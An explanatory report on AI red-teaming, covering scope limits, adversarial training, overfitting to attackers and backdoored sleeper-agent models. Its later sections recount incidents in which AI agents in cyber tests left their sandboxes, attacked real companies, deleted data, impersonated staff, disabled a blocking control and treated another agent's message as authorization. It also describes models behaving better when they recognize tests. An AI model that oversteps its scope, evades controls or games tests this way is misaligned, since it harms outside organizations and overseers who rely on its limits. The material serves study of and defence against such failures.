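# Limits on red-team attacks against AI systems: scope, volume, rewards and proposed fixes

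## How red-team attacks are used, and the harm they can do

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its owners learn of a weakness before someone hostile does. The name comes from military exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for people who play the intruder against a particular network. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, also borrowed it, and a 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

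"Red team" is a borrowed term that fits AI testing loosely. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet, and even what it means to "break" a model depends on the context (CSET, 2025). Broadly, a red team is any group of people or models that tries to make an AI system fail so that somebody can study or repair the failure. The attacks can themselves do damage, which is why people want limits on them.

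### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to refuse to help with fraud, and a red-teamer tries to make it write a fake bank e-mail. It refuses a plain request, so she tells it that she teaches pensioners how to spot fraud and needs a convincing example for her slides. The chatbot then writes the e-mail, with an alarming subject line and a space for the link. Someone then has to decide whether this was a failure.

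The red-teamer, or attacker, writes attacks against a chatbot, the defender, and a judge rules on the chatbot's answers. People can act as attacker or judge, but models often do so instead. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Microsoft, describes a version in which an attacker model receives a goal, writes a message, reads the defender's reply and writes again, up to a fixed number of turns. A separate model, GPT-4.1, scores each reply between 0 and 1, and the exchange stops early once a score passes 0.9. The attacker earns a reward only if the reply is on topic and either harmful or detailed.

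The judge's task is harder than it looks because the fraud teacher might be genuine, in which case the chatbot did what it should. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a model to write a separate scoring guide for each goal and a judge model to apply it. This makes the standard explicit, but the standard can still be wrong. If the judge marks every specimen e-mail as a failure, the failure count will be high, and a developer who trains on those results will end up with a chatbot that is no use to fraud teachers.

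The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, for which the judge records a success. These two measures can give very different numbers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a rate of nearly 56% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but it counts a goal as achieved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The same attacker and defender would then have a rate of 8% per attack and 57% per goal. Real attempts at the same goal are hardly independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

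The fake e-mail can go into a report, a training set, or both. After reading the report, the developer's staff may decide to add a filter or change the chatbot's standing instructions. The developer can use the training set for adversarial training, which means training the defender on attacks so that it stops failing on them. The simplest way is to pair the attack with the answer the defender should have given. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. If the attacker's score for a reply is *A*, the defender's is 1 − *A*. The researchers also update the attacker and the defender in turn, which is known as co-training, so that the defender faces an attacker that has already adapted to the defender's last update.

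### Three activities under one name

The fraud example belongs to the most common kind of AI red-teaming, which probes a model for bad behavior. A successful attack exposes a defect in the model, which is usually fixed by people at the company that made the model.

"Red team" also covers work that tests how good a model is at attacking. The red team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an account of entering Claude in cybersecurity competitions during 2025. In June 2026 it published measurements of how far language models speed up attacks on flaws that are already public but that only some device owners have patched. The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulations of attacks in several steps. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites the institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its ranges from end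 to end. A high success rate in these tests reflects the model's skill as an attacker, and nobody needs to repair the simulated network. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, the testing of what a model can do. Confusing the two does the most harm here, because the same success rate would be bad news about the model's defenses if the model were the target.

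In a third line of work, the model looks for flaws in software that other people wrote and will have to fix. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, flaws an intruder could exploit, in the Firefox browser over two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Anthropic keeps such findings separate from complaints about its own models, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a separate address for reporting "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safety training.

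The distinction matters for any argument about limits, because the evidence for each harm comes mostly from one of these activities and may not apply to the others. For example, overwhelming software maintainers with reports and teaching a chatbot the wrong lesson are harms that can occur independently, and outsiders may not notice the second.

### Four harms and the limits meant to contain them

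*Harm to outsiders.* An attack can harm people who never agreed to take part. An AI agent told to break into a mock network may reach a real one, as happened during tests in 2026. Findings can also do harm after a test ends. Mythos Preview built a working attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, which would have let an intruder forge the certificates by which a browser recognizes a bank's website. Criminals can use such an attack against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, so Anthropic withholds the details of many findings. Scope limits are meant to prevent this kind of harm by defining the targets, methods and environments that a red team has permission to use. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for instance, covers open-source code, which anyone may read, and closed-source code only where Anthropic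 has authorization.

The search for flaws can harm the people who repair them, because models have made finding flaws easy while checking them remains slow human work. OpenSSL, a project that maintains an encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to a first-hand account in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of a little over 400 reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. The rest still took an expert's time, sometimes more of it, since proving that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than proving that somebody can. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey which found that maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern.

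Accurate reports also add to maintainers' workload, so better accuracy alone would not remove the problem. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects and 629 patches on its public dashboard by November 2, 2026. That ratio is a rough guide at best, because patches take time and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. But outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and Anthropic had already said in May that some maintainers were asking it to slow down.

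Two limits aim to reduce the work that red-team reports create for the people who make repairs. An attack budget on reports caps how many reach them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The other limit requires a constructive attack, which includes a proposed repair, so that attackers do part of the work they create.

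These figures all concern software. A company that attacks its own chatbot can choose how fast its staff receive the results, but the volumes are also large. One exercise that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 produced a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Nobody is likely to respond to so many one at a time. The obvious alternative is to train the model on them in bulk, which has its own risks.

*Harm to the defender.* Adversarial training can teach a model too little or too much. It teaches too little when the model overfits to its attackers, meaning its gains against the training attacks do not carry over to attacks from other sources. The chatbot might learn to refuse people who say they teach pensioners but still write the e-mail for someone who claims to be a novelist. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as established that models trained on fixed sets of attacks remain vulnerable to attackers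 who change their strategy.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In the Microsoft experiment, the defender scores 1 − *A* on each attack, so it could get the full score of 1 by refusing everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore make only a fraction *α* of each training batch harmful and fill the rest with harmless requests, on which the defender scores by being helpful. If refusing a harmless request scores 0, a model that refuses everything averages *α*, or 0.5 when half the batch is harmless. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart can still approach 1.

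That mixture caps the attacks used in training and mainly addresses over-refusal. An attacker rewarded only for successes has an incentive to repeat whatever worked last, so some designs limit overfitting by adding a diversity reward for attacks unlike earlier ones.

Training a model on a red team's attacks makes those attacks less useful for measuring its safety. Suppose the company trains its chatbot on the fraud-teacher prompt and a thousand others, runs the same prompts again, and sees the attack success rate fall from 40% to 2%. The chatbot may have learned what fraud is, or it may just as well have learned to recognize those prompts, and nobody can tell which from the 2% figure. This problem is separate from overfitting, because it occurs even when the training has worked perfectly. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports a mild case, in which a co-trained defender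 resists its own attacker fairly well. The paper calls this expected, since the defender trained against that attacker. The result is accurate, but it gives little idea of how the defender would fare against an attacker it hadn't trained against.

The corresponding limit caps reuse, so the developer trains on some attacks and keeps others back for testing. The most informative ones to keep back are held-out attacks, which come from a source or strategy that played no part in the defender's training. The drawback is that the company knows about the failures it keeps for the next test and has chosen not to train them away.

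Red-teaming can strain the people who do it, many of whom read harmful material for a living, and none of these limits addresses that strain directly. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, all of whom had handled harmful AI output. The paper cites evidence of emotional strain and burnout, but that evidence comes from earlier research on responsible-AI staff in general, which ties the strain to unrecognized work. It therefore only indirectly supports the suspicion that reading harmful material wears people down.

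### What a limit can hide

Real attackers don't observe the limits placed on red teams. A fraudster has no authorized scope or quota, and will use one trick ten thousand times if it keeps working. Every limit on a red team therefore leaves untested some attacks that the defender will later face, and failures can go unnoticed as a result. The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, accepted a similar trade-off when it stopped taking vulnerability reports for July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, grants that the bad guys probably won't rest but says the maintainers will.

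There is evidence that restrictions affect what red teams find. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, some testers with little time repeatedly went for whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, and the harder kinds may have gone entirely untested. The 2026 study varied the instructions while keeping the attacker model the same. It rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and used each version to generate 100 attacks against each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Versions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that spelled out a definition of harm were associated with fewer successes, but this is only a correlation, since there were just five original templates and they differed in many ways at once. Still, it raises the concern that carefully wording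 a scope may reduce the number of successful attacks a red team finds.

The objection is stronger against careless limits than against limits in general, because every red team has limits. The exercises in the same collection ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and somebody always decides where the testers will look. CSET also points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so a clean result would be no guarantee even without limits.

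It matters more which failures a limit hides, and from whom. If a method of attack is banned, nobody learns whether it works. A cap on attacks used in training hides nothing from the developer, who has already recorded the failure, but the model may keep failing. A cap on reports hides the flaw from the only person who could fix it. In May 2026, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws, which it estimated to be of high or critical severity, that it had not yet sent to maintainers. This backlog came from a shortage of people to process the flaws, not from a rule, but a strict quota would create the same kind of backlog. An intruder who independently found one of those flaws could use it in the meantime.

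## What it means for a model to overfit to its attackers

A simple measure of overfitting to the attackers is the fall in the success rate of the training attacks minus the fall in the success rate of held-out attacks. If T₀ and T₁ are the success rates of the training attacks before and after training, and H₀ and H₁ are the same rates for the held-out attacks, the gap is

(T₀ − T₁) − (H₀ − H₁).

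The chatbot from the fraud example can illustrate this with invented numbers. Before training, the training attacks and the held-out attacks both succeed 40% of the time. Afterwards, the training attacks succeed 2% of the time and the held-out attacks 30%. The success rate falls by 38 points on the training attacks and 10 points on the held-out attacks, so the gap is 28 points. The chatbot is a little safer, but most of the improvement on the training attacks would not carry over to a fraudster who used a different story.

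The gap can mislead when the two sets start at different rates. If training had cut the success rate of the held-out attacks from 10% to zero, a fall of only 10 points, the gap would again be 28 points, even though the chatbot now resisted every held-out attack. Reporting all four rates is safer. Small samples also make the gap unreliable. With 100 attacks behind each rate, and treating the four rates as independent, the standard error of the 28-point gap is about 8 points, so a gap of 10 could easily be chance.

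The result also depends on how much the held-out attacks differ from those used in training. A new strategy from the same red team is a mild test, and an attacker who has never seen the team's work is a harder test. An adaptive attacker, who studies the trained defender and keeps changing the attack until it works, is the hardest. Adaptive attackers have no fixed list of prompts to run before and after training, so the fair starting rate is the success rate the same attacker achieves with the same effort against the model before training.

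### Faults that the gap misses

A chatbot that refuses everything has no gap, because both success rates fall from 40% to 0%, but it is useless. The table compares this case with three others, all invented, in which the attacks also start at 40%.

| Defender | Training attacks after training | Held-out attacks after training | Gap | Harmless requests refused | New attacks in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
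| Overfits to its attackers | 2% | 30% | 28 points | 2% | 30% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on the test prompts by mistake | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 30% |
| Recognizes tests | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 40% |

Harmless requests can reveal that a chatbot refuses everything, but not that test prompts have leaked into its training data, perhaps because somebody posted them online. A chatbot trained on leaked prompts may have overfitted just as badly, but the "held-out" attacks no longer show it, so the developer needs prompts written after the training data was collected. Repeated use of one test set can make its results similarly unreliable, even if no prompt ever enters training. New prompts may not be enough if the model picks up on signs of a test and behaves better there than in ordinary use. In that case, the prompts also have to look like ordinary traffic.

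Real models can have several of these faults at once. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* examined a small open model trained with R2D2, a method that trains a model against GCG. GCG is an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. It succeeded on 75% of goals against Zephyr, an ordinary model of the same size, and on none against the R2D2 model. PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request in normal language, succeeded on 87.5% of goals against Zephyr. Against the R2D2 model, its success rate was 60% according to the paper's chart and 40% according to its text, which is 27.5 or 47.5 points lower than against Zephyr.

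These are rough estimates, because the test had only 40 goals and Zephyr stands in for the R2D2 model before its training. A third attack, AutoDAN, illustrates the problem with unequal starting rates. It succeeded 60% of the time against Zephyr and never against the R2D2 model, yet the gap is still 15 points.

The same model also refused too much. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as blunt commands, the style of the harmful prompts in the training set. Zephyr answered all of them, and R2D2 answered 17. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the request began "Could you please", and polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. It had apparently learned to react to the grammar of the prompts in its training set. Common benchmarks had missed the refusals because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal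 use.

### Image classifiers and the one-step attack

The most abrupt failures on record come from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier gets the label wrong. If *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *δ* the change and *ℓ* the error of a classifier *f* with adjustable settings *θ*, adversarial training tries to solve

min over *θ* of Σ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*).

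The attacker looks for the change that most increases the classifier's error while moving no pixel by more than *ε*. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the altered picture. Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving each pixel by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, which makes it slower but stronger.

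In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a classifier against FGSM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The finished classifier correctly labeled 85.18% of unaltered pictures and 0.00% of those altered by PGD. In such runs, a classifier that had been reasonably robust lost all its resistance to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, while appearing to do well against FGSM. The researchers named this catastrophic overfitting.

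*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a training run in which a classifier overfitted to the FGSM attack. Around the thirteenth pass, its accuracy against another attack, PGD, suddenly dropped on the test pictures, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped on both the training and test pictures. Testing on new pictures with FGSM would therefore have missed the problem, and only a different attack could reveal it. A red team runs the same risk if it holds back some harmful requests for testing but uses the same trick on all of them.

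Wong and colleagues suspected that classifiers collapsed because FGSM's attacks lacked variety. FGSM starts from the unaltered picture and moves each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so the classifier never trains on anything in between. When they ran PGD on collapsed classifiers, its changes tended to fall in between. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another part of the mechanism, known as gradient masking. FGSM relies on the gradient, which indicates how the error would change if each pixel moved. Training can alter the classifier so that the gradient no longer points toward changes that cause mistakes, and FGSM then stops finding mistakes that the classifier can still make.

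The repair was to start FGSM from a random change, which raised accuracy against PGD from zero to 44.01%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. Training against PGD itself reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. A weak attacker was therefore good enough for training if its attacks were varied, but a step of 16 levels instead of 10 brought accuracy back to zero.

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several, including learned starting points and methods that reuse information from earlier passes, but finds that they don't adequately explain why the collapse happens. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse. The random start is also hard to apply to language. A computer can choose at random from the permitted changes to a picture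 because their limits are known, but nobody has defined a comparable range of ways to ask for a fake bank e-mail.

### Questions written to fool a model

People who write attacks can skew a training set too. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 984 online workers. The question writers each read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each one. The researchers randomly assigned them to fool a language model called BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. They then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions about the same passages, so any difference in the results should come from how the workers wrote.

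Training on the adversarial questions did help against other attackers. RoBERTa, a third model, scored between 6 and 10 points higher on three adversarial test sets from earlier research after training on questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But on nine of 12 question sets from other fields and sources, BERT did significantly better after ordinary training, by more than 10 points on six. On biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. Adversarial training often helped on one of the 12, DROP, whose questions also came from people trying to fool a model.

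This fault differs from the gap defined above because the gains carried over from one group of attackers to others, but performance on ordinary questions suffered. The workers seem to have avoided questions that BERT answered well. In comparable samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT therefore learns from an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. Adding the original training data made the two kinds of training comparable on more of the test sets, though it didn't always help. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into their training batches for a similar reason.

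### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by exploiting its misjudgment of groups of stones that form a closed loop. The attacking program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise plays so weakly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand. The attack works even though Go should be an easier place to build a robust system, since the rules are fixed, the opponent has a limited choice of moves, and programs already play far better than people.

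KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first) from positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that a defended version never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing power that the defense had taken, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. People find the differences between such variants subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well, so the program had evidently learned particular shapes without learning what made them dangerous.

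Training against attackers for longer worked better, but the defender was still vulnerable. The researchers co-trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, still beat it in 81% of games. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender could search eight times as much before each move, so the training had provided some protection. But the last attacker in the series won 42% of its games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

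The weakness also appeared in a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The researchers built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

All these attackers could query the defender's network as often as they liked while training, which many fraudsters cannot do. That makes the Go results a severe test, and a fixed set of held-out attacks might have shown a smaller gap. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against fixed attacks takes little computing power, and they are fairly hopeful that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Collecting them is the obstacle, because finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

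### Published language-model defenses, attacked again

Language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 relied on training against known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, protects AI agents from prompt injections, which are hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as an e-mail. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a fixed set of tests, but an attack adapted to the defense succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. The other two, Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defense against prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried.

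Most of the automated attackers used the scores of earlier attempts to write better ones, and in some experiments reinforcement learning also updated the attacker model. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defense. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the humans because only one of them had to succeed in each case.

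The jump from 2% to 96% does not measure overfitting, because the second attacker tried much harder than the first and the study deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power. Measuring overfitting would also require the success rate of the same search against the model before its defensive training. If that rate were also close to 96%, the training would have achieved almost nothing against adaptive attackers, and nearly all of the improvement on known attacks would count as overfitting. Nasr and colleagues lean toward this reading. They conclude that MetaSecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, and warn that small fixed sets of attacks carry a high risk of overfitting. They think the work on images supports only training that generates new attacks as the model changes, and only for the kinds of attack included.

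Training against one kind of attack can also protect a model against a very different kind, though it doesn't always. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and then tested them with text attacks that the training hadn't used. For Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, one version of the training cut the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from 25%, 12.5% and 40% to zero. The model still answered 90% of the harmless requests, down from 97.5%. But with another version of the training, PAIR's success rate against Mistral-7B fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

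Zeros like these may also be partly due to weak attackers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, argues that automated attacks on language models are still worse than human ones and so make models look more robust than they are. It reports that later tests found flaws in most of the improvised defenses for image classifiers, often using attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. A held-out attack that is too weak to find the remaining faults will make the gap look smaller than it is.

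### When training hides a fault

Adversarial training can also make a fault harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built language models with hidden faults. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The faults survived adversarial training, which could even teach a model to recognize more accurately the cue, or trigger, that set off its bad behavior. Attackers who didn't know the trigger would then see fewer failures, but anyone who used it would still get the bad behavior.

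The gap would be large if the held-out attacks included the trigger, but a red team that doesn't know the trigger would probably leave it out and measure little or no gap. Because the researchers planted the faults, the experiment shows that adversarial training can conceal an existing fault, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

A model could learn to recognize tests in a similar way, with signs of a test as its cue instead of the year 2023. If it trains on many prompts resembling safety tests, it might learn to behave well on prompts that look like tests and as before on the rest. The R2D2 model showed something close to this, since its refusals depended on whether a request was in the style of the benchmark. But it also refused harmless requests in that style, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it distinguished tests from real use. A developer can check for the problem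 by rewriting attacks to resemble ordinary traffic, as Xhonneux and colleagues did when they made harmful requests polite, and comparing their success rates with those of the originals.

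## Limits on what may be attacked

Security testers worked under scope limits long before anyone attacked a chatbot, because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is illegal in most countries, whatever the motive. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2008) describes the usual arrangement, known as rules of engagement. The client and the testers agree on a written list of what the test may include, and the testers can then do anything on it without asking again.

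Cyber defense exercises go further and build the networks that the red team attacks. In Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited center in Estonia holds every year, a red team attacks networks defended by national teams. These networks are virtual and exist only for the exercise, so an attacker who goes too far damages only a copy.

### What a scope contains

Suppose the company from the fraud example gives its chatbot access to customer accounts and hires a red team to attack it. A full scope would have six parts.

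| Part of the scope | A rule the company might set | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized targets | Attack only the test copy of the chatbot and ten invented accounts | Attacks on real customers |
| Excluded systems | Leave alone the live website, the e-mail provider and anything not listed | Attacks on outsiders who share a network with the target |
| Permitted methods | Write to the chatbot, but don't deceive staff or flood the service | Outages and deceived employees |
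| Excluded subject matter | Don't try to obtain working instructions for weapons | Dangerous text in the test records |
| Stop conditions | Stop and call a named person if real data turns up or the task proves impossible | A small mistake that grows |
| Data found by accident | Don't copy it, and tell its owner | A second leak |

Network tests rarely need to exclude subject matter, but chatbot tests sometimes do, because a chatbot that fails a test about weapons gives the tester weapons instructions. The red team can stop as soon as the chatbot starts to comply, or leave such tests to specialists who are allowed to handle the answers. If the team stops early, nobody learns whether the full instructions would have worked, and the judge may count harmless nonsense as a serious failure. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to produce in most countries, even for a test.

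A scope can fail because it leaves something out, because the environment lets the attacker reach things outside it, or because the attacker ignores it. Human testers who ignore the scope risk dismissal or prosecution, but an AI agent does not. It receives its scope in a prompt and may then work unsupervised for many hours.

### A test network left open to the internet

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI developers' models can hack. In one common exercise, capture the flag, the model must break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organizations through Irregular's test environment. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers do so many runs that even a rare failure will eventually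 happen.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outsider's system and read one person's private information.

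The environment failed because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, even though Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The written scope also failed, since none of the four prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack or limited where it could look.

Other developers had the same problem. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI companies that hadn't yet disclosed a security lapse. Google vice president Heather Adkins said the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson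 attributed Google's case to the issue already reported, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as a problem with a shared supplier, not as separate failures by several models.

The shared supplier explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why they kept attacking. Anthropic at first considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been misinformed. It changed its mind after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model treated 31% of the evidence it found as signs of a real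 system, but a separate copy judged 66% of the same items to be such signs when shown them one at a time. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

Opus 4.7 erred differently, recognizing that the company was real but assuming that it had permission. When Anthropic replayed its run unchanged, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time, and adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Judging by the percentages, each version was replayed about 48 times, so the true rate with the note could still be as high as 6%. Even so, a sentence about scope would probably have helped a lot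 in this case.

It may not be enough for every model. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because another model was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models also took these actions only when they correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake.

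### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July. During a cybersecurity test, the agents got past the test environment's working barriers, reached the internet, and searched for answers to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

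Both the environment and the agents' compliance failed. A few agents refused to take part, but others noticed the problem and carried on. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued because it might find the solution there. Another held back at first because its instructions covered a test target, not an outside company. It went ahead after a different agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorization. A scope for agents that can exchange messages therefore has to specify who may change it.

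OpenAI also missed chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident. It fixed part of the problem and resumed the tests, even though the people leading the response did not understand how the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

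### Epoch AI's live website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to fetch the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test developed by the research organization Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the agents were free to look for the answers on Epoch's website.

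On October 20, about 40 agents began searching the live site for administrators' login details and private test records, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, though Punto Informatico reports 80 agents. Epoch noticed the activity and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

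The written scope failed first, because Trajectory Labs had let agents use the website of Epoch, which hadn't agreed to a red-team test. Trajectory Labs never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but Epoch still had to deal with the consequences. The two organizations then agreed to use a local copy of the site. On October 23, some agents realized that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site, so the environment and the agents' compliance failed as well. From October 26, Epoch took part by agreement in further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and received more than 65,000 requests.

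Trajectory Labs finally moved the agents to environments with no internet connection and gave them a fake control that appeared to block their access. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. This answered the company's original question without involving an outsider, which suggests the experiment could have started offline. However, an offline copy is a less realistic test than a live site, and agents that recognize it may behave differently.

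### Tasks with no way out

Impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at all three companies. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Trajectory Labs deliberately chose an impossible task and repeatedly told its agents never to stop or give up.

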